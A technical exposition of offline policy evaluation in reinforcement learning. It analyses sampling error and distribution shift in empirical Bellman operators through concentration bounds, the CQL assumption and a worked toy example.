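# Sampling error and distribution-shift error in empirical Bellman operators for offline policy evaluation

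## The Bellman operator and its estimate from a fixed dataset

Offline policy evaluation estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using only records that a different rule produced. For example, a hospital might want to know how patients would fare under a new dosing protocol. Trying the protocol could harm them, but the hospital has years of charts from doctors who followed the old one. The problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions in which each choice affects the situation the next one faces. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the offline setting as one in which the dataset is collected once, with no further interaction with the environment. The rule that produced the data, called the behaviour policy, may be unknown.

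Many estimators use the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a decision equal to its expected immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. They replace the unknown expectations with averages over the dataset and apply the resulting update repeatedly. These averages can be wrong because the dataset is finite, and the error can be large where the dataset contains few examples of what the new policy would do.

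### Policies, values and the Bellman operator

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of then moving to state $s'$, a distribution $d_0$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in every state. The goal is to estimate the value of the target policy $\pi$ from data in which the behaviour policy $\beta$ chose the actions.

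The value of the target policy is its expected total reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead shrunk by $\gamma^t$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead is weighted by about 0.35. The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expected sum when the process starts in state $s$ with action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over starting states $s$ and actions $a$ chosen by $\pi$ is $J(\pi)$.

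The survival example is a toy problem small enough to check by hand. It has one non-terminal state, G, where the process starts. The target action gives a reward of 1, after which the process stays in G with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends. The other action gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the process. The target policy always takes the target action, and the discount is 0.9. The expected discounted reward shrinks by a factor of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ at each step, so the policy's value is $1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots = 1/(1-0.81) \approx 5.26$. The other action has a Q-value of 0.5 because no reward follows it.

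The Bellman operator $T^\pi$ takes any guess $f$ at the Q-function and returns a new one:

$$(T^\pi f)(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'}\sum_{a'} f(s',a')\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

Applying the operator at one state-action pair is called a backup. In the survival example, only the entry for the target action, $x$, matters, and the operator maps it to $1 + 0.81x$. Starting from 0, repeated application gives 1, then 1.81, then 2.47, reaching 4.62 after ten applications and 5.19 after twenty. The operator's only fixed point is 5.26.

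Convergence of this kind holds in general, and Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, state the property behind it. The operator is a contraction: for any two guesses,

$$\|T^\pi f - T^\pi g\|_\infty \le \gamma\, \|f - g\|_\infty,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry. It follows that exactly one function satisfies $f = T^\pi f$, namely $Q^\pi$, and that $k$ applications from any starting guess leave at most $\gamma^k$ of the initial error. The survival example converges a little faster, by a factor of 0.81 per step, because the process may end before the next reward arrives.

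### Replacing expectations with averages

Computing $T^\pi$ requires $P$ and $R$, which the evaluator does not know. The available data are $n$ transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. In the survival example, $n = 1{,}000$ and every transition starts in G. The behaviour policy took the target action in 100 of them (10%). In the other 900 it took the other action, which gave a reward of 0.5 and ended the process.

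Theorists simplify how such data arise. Jiang and Xie treat the transitions as independent draws. Jamieson, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture from a University of Washington course, takes the number of samples at each state-action pair as given and assumes every pair has at least one. Real logs consist of trajectories, whose successive transitions depend on one another.

A less obvious but usual assumption is that the behaviour policy chose actions using only recorded information, so nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and its outcome. *17. Introduction*, from RL Theory's online lecture notes, gives an example where this assumption fails. One action succeeds 10% of the time and another 90%, and an unrecorded variable determines which one succeeds on each occasion. The behaviour policy could see this variable and always chose the action that would succeed. Every recorded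 reward is therefore 1 for both actions, and no amount of such data would reveal that one is nine times as good as the other. This failure is neither sampling error nor distribution shift.

Given that, the estimate is simple as long as a table can hold one entry per state-action pair, which the literature calls the tabular case. Write $n(s,a)$ for the number of recorded transitions that start with action $a$ in state $s$. The empirical Bellman operator averages over them:

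$$(\hat T^\pi f)(s,a) = \frac{1}{n(s,a)} \sum_{i:\, s_i=s,\, a_i=a} \Big( r_i + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid s'_i)\, f(s'_i,a') \Big).$$

*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes this count-weighted average backwards from the last step of a fixed-length process. Notation varies. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which proposes a method that deliberately keeps value estimates low, writes $\hat{\mathcal B}^\pi$ for the same kind of operator.

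The inner sum uses $\pi$ itself, since the evaluator knows the target policy and needs no samples of its choices. The behaviour policy, which need not be known, enters only through the number of transitions in each average. Averaging by state alone would instead weight actions by how often the behaviour policy chose them. Across all 1,000 transitions from G, the mean reward is 0.55 and about 9% of transitions lead back to G, so a table of state values would settle near $0.55/(1-0.081) = 0.60$. That is the value of the behaviour policy, far below 5.26. *Reducing Sampling Error in Batch Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) addresses a related problem in methods that learn state values from a batch of transitions, where the updates weight each action by its frequency in the batch. Its remedy is to estimate those frequencies and reweight the updates.

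### The model inside the operator

The same counts also define an estimated decision process. Let $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the fraction of the $n(s,a)$ transitions that ended in $s'$, and let $\hat r(s,a)$ be their mean reward. Then $\hat T^\pi$ is exactly the Bellman operator of the process with those rewards and probabilities. It is therefore a contraction, and applying it repeatedly from any starting guess converges to its only fixed point $\hat Q^\pi$, which is the exact Q-function of $\pi$ in the estimated process. Jamieson's *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* gives this Q-function in closed form for known rewards. With estimated rewards, the formula is $\hat Q^\pi = (I - \gamma \hat P^\pi)^{-1} \hat r$, where $\hat P^\pi$ is the matrix of estimated transition probabilities between state-action pairs under $\pi$.

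The procedure is called "plug-in" or "certainty equivalence" because the evaluator treats the estimated model as if it were the true one. That model is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the process (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*). A method can solve the estimated model without ever constructing it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) proved in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that tabular Q-learning, which updates one entry at a time from sampled transitions to find the best policy, converges to the optimal values of the process built from the batch's counts when trained on a fixed batch.

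Pooling transitions by state-action pair also has the practical benefit of joining fragments of different trajectories. In an example from Wang and colleagues, no recorded trajectory goes all the way from one state through a second to a third, but different trajectories cover each leg, so the estimated model contains the whole path.

Suppose 88 of the 100 recorded uses of the target action led back to G, instead of the 90 expected from the true probability. The empirical operator then maps $x$ to $1 + 0.9 \times 0.88\,x = 1 + 0.792x$, and its fixed point is $1/0.208 = 4.81$.

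### Pairs with no data

The average is undefined when $n(s,a) = 0$. Wang and colleagues define it only where the count is positive, while others adopt a convention for the unvisited pairs. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2023) sets the estimated reward and all the estimated transition probabilities to 0. RL Theory's notes also set the reward to 0 but make the next state uniformly random. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also make the next state uniformly random but treat the reward as known. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup send the process to an artificial terminal state and set the reward to the value table's initial entry for $(s,a)$. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) uses the same rule.

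These choices don't matter for pairs that the target policy never reaches, but they can change the estimate for pairs it does reach. Suppose the survival dataset contained no uses of the target action. Setting everything to 0 gives the action a value of 0, and so does RL Theory's rule. Yin and Wang's rule, adapted to the discounted setting, gives a reward of 1 and an even chance of staying in G, so the value is $1/(1-0.45) = 1.82$. The terminal-state rule returns the initial entry, whether that was 0 or 100. The true value is 5.26, and the data give no reason to prefer any of these answers. According to the RL Theory notes, the choice makes no difference to their results. This is reasonable because their error bounds depend on the smallest count and become infinite when it is zero.

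*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two states. All rewards are 0, so all true values are 0, and the dataset contains only the transition from the first state to the second. If the first state has value $C$ and the second has value $C/\gamma$, the Bellman equation holds at the one recorded pair for any $C$. The equation therefore has infinitely many solutions on this dataset, and a convention for missing pairs picks one of them.

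### What "error" refers to

Even when the dataset contains every state-action pair, "the error" of an evaluation can mean several quantities of quite different sizes, as the survival example with its 88 continuations shows.

The error of a single backup is the difference $(\hat T^\pi f)(s,a) - (T^\pi f)(s,a)$ for one fixed function $f$. This is sampling error in the strict sense, and it depends on $f$. For the target action it equals $0.9 \times (0.88 - 0.90)\,x = -0.018x$, which is 0 for $f = 0$ and $-0.095$ for $f = Q^\pi$. The function must be fixed because the usual concentration bounds, which limit how far an average strays from its mean, apply to a function chosen independently of the samples. They do not apply to the estimate $\hat Q^\pi$, which is computed from those samples.

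The error of the estimated Q-function, $\hat Q^\pi - Q^\pi$, has one entry for each state-action pair. At the target action it is $4.81 - 5.26 = -0.46$, nearly five times the error of backing up $Q^\pi$ once, because each return to G repeats the same error. At the other action it is zero. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup define this difference with the opposite sign and call it tabular extrapolation error, so signs need checking when comparing papers.

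The estimated policy value $\hat J(\pi)$ averages $\hat Q^\pi$ over starting states and the target policy's first actions, so its error, $\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)$, is a single number. In the survival example this error is also $-0.46$, because the process always starts in G and the policy always takes the target action. In general it can be far smaller than the errors in the table. If two equally likely starting states have errors of $+0.4$ and $-0.4$, the errors cancel and $\hat J(\pi)$ is exact. Errors on actions the policy never takes have no direct effect on the average either. If the survival example's estimate for the other action were mistakenly 3 instead of 0.5, the Q-function would be off by 2.5 at that entry, but $\hat J(\pi)$ would not change.

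People often use the Bellman error, $f - T^\pi f$, as a stand-in for the error of a Q-function because it does not involve the unknown $Q^\pi$. The plug-in estimate has no Bellman error under $\hat T^\pi$, and under the true operator its Bellman error at the target action is only $-0.087$. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues show how weakly the Bellman error can be related to the error of the Q-function. Adding 1 to $Q^\pi$ everywhere gives a Bellman error of only $1-\gamma$, because errors of the same sign on both sides of the Bellman equation largely cancel. Adding or subtracting 1 at random, with equal probability, leaves the Q-function just as far off but gives an average absolute Bellman error of 1. Adding $1/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere also gives a Bellman error of 1, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ that function is wrong by 100 at every state-action pair.

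### Where the policy goes and where the data lie

Each pair has its own backup error, but the target policy does not visit all pairs equally often. Its occupancy measures how often:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Work on processes of fixed length, such as Yin and Wang's, instead averages over the steps with equal weights. In the survival example, the process is still in G at step $t$ with probability $0.9^t$, so the target action has an occupancy of $0.1/(1-0.81) = 0.526$. The remaining 0.474 is the share of the steps after the process ends, when there are no rewards. Multiplying the occupancy by the reward and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the policy's value again, $0.526 \times 1 / 0.1 = 5.26$.

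The data distribution $d^D(s,a)$ is the fraction of the dataset that comes from each state-action pair, here 0.1 for the target action and 0.9 for the other. Distribution shift is the mismatch between $d^\pi$ and $d^D$, which most analyses measure with the density ratio $d^\pi/d^D$. The target policy spends 53% of its discounted time on the pair that supplies 10% of the transitions and none on the pair that supplies the other 90%, so 900 of the 1,000 transitions do not affect the estimate of its value.

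## Sampling error in a single backup

Concentration bounds for averages apply only to a function fixed in advance, but in offline evaluation the function being backed up is usually learned from the data. Much of the technical work in this field deals with this dependence.

For a pair $(s,a)$ and a function $f$, each recorded transition supplies one number,

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma V(s'_i), \qquad V(s') = \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\, f(s',a').$$

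The empirical backup is the mean of the $n(s,a)$ numbers, and the true backup $(T^\pi f)(s,a)$ is their expectation.

### One pair and one fixed function

Suppose that $f$ does not depend on the data, that the transitions are independent draws, and that every $y_i$ lies in an interval of width $b$. Write $\bar y$ for the mean, $\mu$ for the true backup and, in this derivation only, $m$ for the count $n(s,a)$. A nonnegative quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its expectation divided by the threshold. Applying this to $e^{\lambda m(\bar y-\mu)}$ for any $\lambda>0$ gives

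$$\Pr(\bar y-\mu\ge t)\;\le\; e^{-\lambda m t}\prod_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(y_i-\mu)}\big]\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(-\lambda m t+\tfrac{m\lambda^2b^2}{8}\Big).$$

Independence turns the expectation of a product into a product of expectations, and the width $b$ caps each factor at $e^{\lambda^2b^2/8}$. The choice $\lambda=4t/b^2$ makes the right-hand side smallest, at $\exp(-2mt^2/b^2)$. Errors in the other direction obey the same bound. Setting twice this probability equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives Hoeffding's inequality: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

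$$\big|(\hat T^\pi f-T^\pi f)(s,a)\big|\;\le\; b\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\,n(s,a)}}.$$

In the survival example with $f=Q^\pi$, the target action yields $y=5.74$ when the process stays in G and $y=1$ when it ends, so $b=4.74$. With 100 recorded uses of the action, Hoeffding's bound at 95% confidence is 0.64. The standard deviation of a single $y$ is $4.74\times\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}=1.42$, so the standard deviation of the average is 0.142, and about 95% of datasets would give an error below 0.28. Hoeffding's bound is therefore more than twice as wide as necessary. An evaluator who knew only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 would have to use $b=1/(1-\gamma)=10$, which would increase the bound to 1.36.

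Part of the slack comes from using only the width. For a given width, Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the most variable distribution, a fair coin toss between the two ends, whereas the survival outcomes split 90 to 10. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance $\sigma^2$ of $r+\gamma V(s')$ instead. In the form that Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) give in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, extended here to include the reward, it reads

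$$\big|(\hat T^\pi f-T^\pi f)(s,a)\big|\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{n(s,a)}}+\frac{2b\log(4/\delta)}{3\,n(s,a)}.$$

For the 100 uses of the target action, Bernstein's bound is $0.42+0.14=0.56$, a modest gain. The second term shrinks faster than the first, so the gain grows with the data. At 10,000 uses, Bernstein's bound is 0.043 and the other bound is 0.064. Below about 39 uses, Bernstein's bound is wider.

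Bernstein's inequality also requires the variance, which the evaluator does not know. An empirical version, which Chen and colleagues quote from Maurer and Pontil, uses the sample variance instead but has a larger second term. If 88 of the 100 uses led back to G, it gives a bound of 0.95, which is looser than Hoeffding's. In this example, it takes nearly 500 uses before the empirical version is reliably tighter.

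An evaluation backs up every state-action pair, so the bound has to hold at all of them simultaneously. The standard way to ensure this is the union bound, which divides $\delta$ by the number of bounds that must hold. That number enters each bound only through a logarithm. With a million pairs instead of one, Hoeffding's bound for the target action rises from 0.64 to 1.40.

### When the function comes from the same data

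These inequalities do not cover most of the functions that an evaluator backs up. If the evaluator starts from a fixed guess, only the first application of $\hat T^\pi$ uses a fixed function. Its output is a set of averages over the data, which the second application backs up through the same transitions. Each $y_i$ then depends on the whole dataset, so the step that split the expectation of a product is no longer valid.

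Hoeffding's bound can fail badly when $f$ depends on the data. Suppose an action leads to one of a million equally likely states and the dataset records 100 uses of it. Let $f$ equal 1 on the next states that appear in the data and 0 everywhere else. The empirical average of $f$ is 1, but its true expectation is at most 0.0001. The error is therefore at least 0.9999, while Hoeffding's bound for a function of width 1 and 100 samples is 0.14.

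An estimated Q-function is much less extreme than this, but it is correlated with the sampling errors in its data. If 95 of the 100 uses in the survival example had led back to G, the estimate would be 6.90 instead of 5.26. The backup error would then be 0.31 at the estimated function and 0.24 at the true one, because the extra transitions to G raise both the sample average and the estimated function.

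For a target policy fixed in advance, there is an almost free way out. Both Q-functions are fixed points, so

$$\hat Q^\pi-Q^\pi=\hat T^\pi\hat Q^\pi-T^\pi Q^\pi=\gamma\hat P^\pi(\hat Q^\pi-Q^\pi)+(\hat T^\pi Q^\pi-T^\pi Q^\pi),$$

and moving the first term to the left gives

$$\hat Q^\pi-Q^\pi=(I-\gamma\hat P^\pi)^{-1}\,(\hat T^\pi Q^\pi-T^\pi Q^\pi).$$

The only remaining backup error is the one at $Q^\pi$, which is unknown but not random, so Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities apply to it directly. The inverse matrix depends on the data, but its entries are always nonnegative and each row always sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Jamieson proves the identity for known rewards, calling it the "simulation lemma", and Chen and colleagues base their analysis of policy evaluation on it. In the survival example with 88 returns, dividing the backup error of $-0.095$ by $1-0.792$ gives the error of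 $-0.46$ in the estimated value.

The identity still holds if we use the data to choose the target policy, but then $Q^\pi$ is random too. Jamieson warns that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the value function of such a policy would be incorrect.

### Bounds that hold for many functions at once

The bluntest remedy is to bound the error of the whole estimated transition distribution. For any $V$ at all,

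$$\Big|\sum_{s'}(\hat P-P)(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big|\;\le\;\tfrac12\big(\max V-\min V\big)\,\big\|\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)-P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1,$$

where the L1 distance $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences over next states. Jamieson bounds this distance by noticing that it is the largest value of $\sum_{s'} z(s')(\hat P-P)(s'\mid s,a)$ over all vectors $z$ with entries $+1$ or $-1$. Each such vector is a fixed function, so Hoeffding's inequality covers it, and a union bound covers all $2^S$ of them, where $S$ is the number of states. The logarithm of $2^S$ is proportional to $S$, which puts a factor of $\sqrt S$ into the error. The standard version is due to Weissman and colleagues (2003), whose inequality Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020) restate in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

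$$\|\hat P-P\|_1\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big((2^S-2)/\delta\big)}{n(s,a)}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(2/\delta)}{n(s,a)}}.$$

The survival example has two possible next states, G and the end, and the first form gives 0.64 again, so the bound covers every function without becoming looser. With 1,000 possible next states and the same range of values, the L1 bound at 100 samples is 3.7, which is useless because the L1 distance between two distributions is at most 2. At 10,000 samples, the resulting bound on the backup is 0.88, nearly 14 times Hoeffding's 0.064 for a single function.

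The L1 bound grows with $S$ mostly because the worst-case error does. Qian and colleagues calculated that, for large samples from a uniform distribution over $S$ next states, the largest error over functions between 0 and 1 averages about $\sqrt{(S-1)/(2\pi n(s,a))}$. With 1,000 states and 10,000 samples, that is 0.126, while the L1 bound gives 0.187. Their calculation contradicts an inequality published by Agrawal and Jia in 2017 that does not depend on $S$.

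However, an evaluator rarely needs accuracy for the worst function. Chen and colleagues show that with a simulator and a fixed policy, the number of samples needed for accurate values grows roughly in proportion to $S$, although the transition matrix has on the order of $S^2$ unknown entries, so values can be accurate even when the estimated transition probabilities are poor.

A compromise with a smaller penalty is a union bound over a set of candidate functions chosen in advance. For a finite set $\mathcal F$, the $\log(2/\delta)$ in Hoeffding's inequality becomes $\log(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)$, so a million candidates widen the bound as much as a million pairs did above. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a bound of this type that holds simultaneously for every combination of a policy, a reward function and a Q-function from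 three finite classes, so it still holds when the choices within those classes depend on the data. For infinite classes, the usual approach is to cover the class with a fine grid and count the grid points. If the class contains every possible table over $S$ states, the number of grid points grows exponentially in $S$, which brings back the factor of $\sqrt S$.

### Breaking the dependence

Leave-one-out arguments use the fact that a value function depends only weakly on the transitions recorded at any one state. For each state $s$ and number $u$, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) modifies the estimated process so that $s$ always leads back to itself with reward $(1-\gamma)u$, which gives it value exactly $u$, and leaves everything else unchanged. The value function of the modified process does not depend on the transitions recorded at $s$,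 so Hoeffding's inequality applies to backups there. If $u$ equals the value of $s$ in the original estimated process, the two processes have the same value function.

Because the right $u$ depends on the data, the proof takes a union bound over a grid of possible values and adds a rounding error. In the survival example, a grid of 101 values from 0 to 10 raises Hoeffding's bound near $u=5.26$ from 0.64 to 0.97, plus at most 0.05 for rounding. The L1 bound is tighter with only two next states, but the leave-one-out bound is tighter with many because it does not grow with $\sqrt S$.

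*Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a leave-one-out argument, removing one state-action pair at a time, to handle the optimal policy of the estimated process, provided that no other action ties with the best one. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the argument to offline data, where the counts differ between pairs, because its algorithm reuses all samples in every iteration. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) turns the argument into a general lemma, which requires only a set of substitute functions, each independent of the transitions at the pair, one of which lies within $1/n$ of the real function everywhere. Replacing the real function with that substitute changes the backup error by at most $2/n$.

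The grid leaves an extra logarithmic factor, which grows with the required accuracy or with the length of the horizon. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) removes this factor by using a scalar Bellman residual that changes monotonically with $u$, so controlling the residual at two endpoints controls it everywhere between them. The paper assumes a simulator that samples each state-action pair equally often, and the number of samples its method needs to find a near-optimal policy matches the paper's lower bound up to a constant.

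Sample splitting is simpler but usually uses the data less efficiently. The evaluator divides the data into $K$ parts and uses a different part for each of $K$ backups, so the function being backed up never depends on the transitions used to estimate that backup. Each backup has only $1/K$ of the data, which makes its sampling error larger by a factor of $\sqrt K$. In the survival example, 22 backups bring the error from the starting guess below 1%, but splitting the data among them leaves only four or five uses of the target action for each backup. Some of this loss is recovered when the backups are chained together, because their independent errors partly cancel.

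When a process has a fixed length and separate data for each step, the evaluator does not need to split the data further. The evaluator works backwards from the last step, so the function backed up at step $h$ depends only on data from later steps. Jamieson conditions on those data, which makes the function fixed, and then applies Hoeffding's inequality.

### The assumption in conservative Q-learning

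Papers on offline reinforcement learning often assume a concentration bound instead of deriving one. A widely used version is in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the CQL paper by Kumar and colleagues. In the notation used here, the proofs assume that with high probability, for all $Q$ and all pairs in the dataset,

$$\big|(\hat T^\pi Q-T^\pi Q)(s,a)\big|\;\le\;\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{n(s,a)}},$$

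where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. The main text first writes the bound as $C/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, with the scale of the values folded into the constant, and the theorem after it restores the factor.

An appendix derives the bound from two separate assumptions. The mean recorded reward is within $C_r/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ of the true one, and the estimated transition distribution is within $C_T/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ of the true one in L1 distance. The triangle inequality splits the backup error into a reward part and a transition part. The transition part is at most $\gamma$ times the L1 distance times the largest absolute value of $Q$, which the paper takes to be $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Together,

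$$\big|(\hat T^\pi Q-T^\pi Q)(s,a)\big|\;\le\;\frac{C_r+2\gamma\, C_T R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}},$$

and matching the two forms gives $C=(1-\gamma)C_r/R_{\max}+2\gamma C_T$.

"For all $Q$" therefore means all $Q$ within that limit, because doubling $Q$ doubles the transition part of the error. Kumar and colleagues note that an implementation can keep $Q$ bounded by clamping Q-values to the interval from $-2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ to $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Within the limit, the bound also covers functions computed from the same data, since an L1 bound covers every function.

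The paper mentions that the constant depends on $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ but does not spell out how it depends on the number of states, $S$. With the inequality of Weissman and colleagues, $C_T$ grows like $\sqrt S$. For $\gamma=0.9$, known rewards and 95% confidence at a single pair, $C$ is 4.9 with two states and 67 with 1,000. Covering all pairs at once adds the logarithm of their number inside the square root. The main text also describes the constant as depending on the variance of rewards and transitions, but the derivation uses no variances. Any benefit from low variance would have to come in through $C_r$ and $C_T$.

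For the survival example's 100 uses, the bound is 4.9, almost as large as the policy's value of 5.26. Hoeffding's inequality gave 0.64 for the same data. The L1 bound is tight with two next states, so the whole gap comes from the limit on $Q$. The derivation multiplies the L1 distance by 20, whereas half the actual range of $V$ is 2.63. The assumption gives a sound rate in $n(s,a)$ for tables and independent transitions, but it is too loose to be useful as a numerical error bar at this sample size. CQL uses it to determine how large a penalty would guarantee underestimation, and a loose constant makes that penalty larger than necessary.

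The right-hand side is infinite when $n(s,a)=0$. The paper replaces $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ at such pairs with a very large finite number, at least $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If the empirical backup at a missing pair is 0, clamping $Q$ already limits the error to at most $(1+\gamma)R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the replacement value contains no information from the data. To keep the derivation simple, the paper also assumes that the dataset contains every action in every recorded state, which rules out missing pairs at those states.

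Small positive counts are hardly better than zero counts. Kumar and colleagues point out that a dataset may contain only the lucky outcome of a random transition. If the target action was recorded only once, there is a 90% chance that it led back to G. In that case, the estimated process never ends and the estimated value is 10.

### Rewards, counts and trajectories

Everything so far has assumed rewards in a bounded range, counts that are simply given, and independent transitions. Real logs may violate all three.

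Hoeffding's bound extends to unbounded rewards with light tails, meaning that large deviations are about as rare as under a normal distribution, with a scale parameter replacing the width. If only the variance is finite, Chebyshev's inequality still bounds the error by $\sigma/\sqrt{n(s,a)\,\delta}$. In the survival example, this bound is 0.64 at 95% confidence, as good as Hoeffding's, but at 99.9% it is 4.5 against Hoeffding's 0.92. Union bounds need a tiny failure probability at each pair, so heavy-tailed rewards loosen the bounds most when there are many pairs. Much of the theory avoids the problem by treating rewards as known, as Chen and colleagues and Zurek and Chen do.

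The counts are random because the behaviour policy and the environment produce them. This randomness does little harm if the transitions are independent draws from the data distribution, because the next states are still independent given the counts, and the bounds hold for whatever counts occurred. Predicting the error before seeing the data also requires a bound on how far a count can fall below its expectation. With 1,000 draws, a bound in Chen and colleagues' book limits the chance that a pair with a 10% share appears fewer than 50 times to about 4 in a million. A pair with a 0.1% share has a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

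When transitions come from trajectories, the count for a state-action pair can depend on the outcomes of those transitions. Suppose the record is a single episode in which the behaviour policy kept taking the target action until the process ended. If it took the action $k$ times, exactly $k-1$ of them led back to G, so the count determines the estimated probability of staying, $1-1/k$. Averaged over possible episodes, this estimate is 0.74, while the true probability is 0.9. Pooling many episodes shrinks this bias, but given the count, the outcomes still cannot be treated as independent draws from the transition distribution.

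By the Markov property, each time the process takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is drawn from $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ independently of the past. The outcomes at each pair can therefore be treated as a list drawn in advance, where the $k$-th entry gives the next state on the $k$-th visit. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the first $k$ entries for any fixed $k$, and a union bound over all $k$ up to the size of the dataset accounts for the random number of visits. With 1,000 transitions, this raises the survival example's bound from 0.64 to 1.09.

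Martingale inequalities use the same property directly. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality requires only that the difference between $y$ and the true backup have expectation zero given the past at each step, and that each term have a limit. These limits must be set before anyone knows which of the 1,000 transitions will use the target action, so the full limit applies to all 1,000, and the bound for the average over the 100 actual uses is 3.7. Freedman's inequality replaces the limits with the variances of the terms given the past, which are zero wherever the behaviour policy took the other action. The version that Chen and colleagues give yields a bound of 1.2, about twice the 0.56 that Bernstein's inequality gave for independent draws.

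None of this requires the trajectory to mix, meaning that the influence of its past states fades over time. Mixing matters for how closely the visits in the data match their long-run frequencies. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) therefore uses a martingale bound for the error in the one-step transitions and a Bernstein bound for Markov chains for averages over the visited states. The Bernstein bound depends on the spectral gap $g$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how fast the chain mixes. Its main term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{ng}$, so with $g=0.1$ a log of 1,000 successive transitions estimates these averages roughly as accurately as 100 independent ones.

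If the dataset consists of many separate trajectories, an analysis can treat each trajectory as one independent sample, as *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* does. Dependence within a trajectory is then not a problem, but the sample size in the bound is the number of trajectories, which may be far smaller than the number of transitions.

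## How errors in single backups add up to an error in a policy's value

With 100 recorded uses of the target action, the survival example's backup of $Q^\pi$ has a standard deviation of 0.142. The estimated value has a standard deviation of about 0.748, which is 5.26 times as large, because the error recurs each time the policy comes back to G. In general, how much a backup error grows depends on how often the target policy comes back to the state-action pair where the error occurs.

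### From backups to the Q-function

The identity derived above for the error $\hat Q^\pi-Q^\pi$ combines the estimated transitions with the true Q-function. A twin identity swaps the two. Both Q-functions are fixed points, so $\hat Q^\pi-Q^\pi=\hat T^\pi\hat Q^\pi-T^\pi Q^\pi$. Adding and subtracting $T^\pi\hat Q^\pi$ gives

$$\hat Q^\pi-Q^\pi=(\hat T^\pi\hat Q^\pi-T^\pi\hat Q^\pi)+(T^\pi\hat Q^\pi-T^\pi Q^\pi).$$

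The rewards cancel in the second bracket, which leaves $\gamma P^\pi(\hat Q^\pi-Q^\pi)$, where $P^\pi$ is the true transition matrix between state-action pairs under $\pi$. Moving this term to the left and inverting gives

$$\hat Q^\pi-Q^\pi=(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}\,(\hat T^\pi-T^\pi)\,\hat Q^\pi.$$

Both forms are exact, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* proves them for known rewards. If 88 of the 100 uses led back to G, the error of backing up $\hat Q^\pi$ is $-0.087$, and dividing it by $1-0.81$ gives $-0.46$, which matches the earlier form. The earlier form suits concentration bounds. The new form has the true transitions in the inverse matrix, so it shows which backup errors matter for a given policy.

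The inverse matrix is a sum over future steps:

$$(I-\gamma P^\pi)^{-1}=I+\gamma P^\pi+\gamma^2(P^\pi)^2+\dots$$

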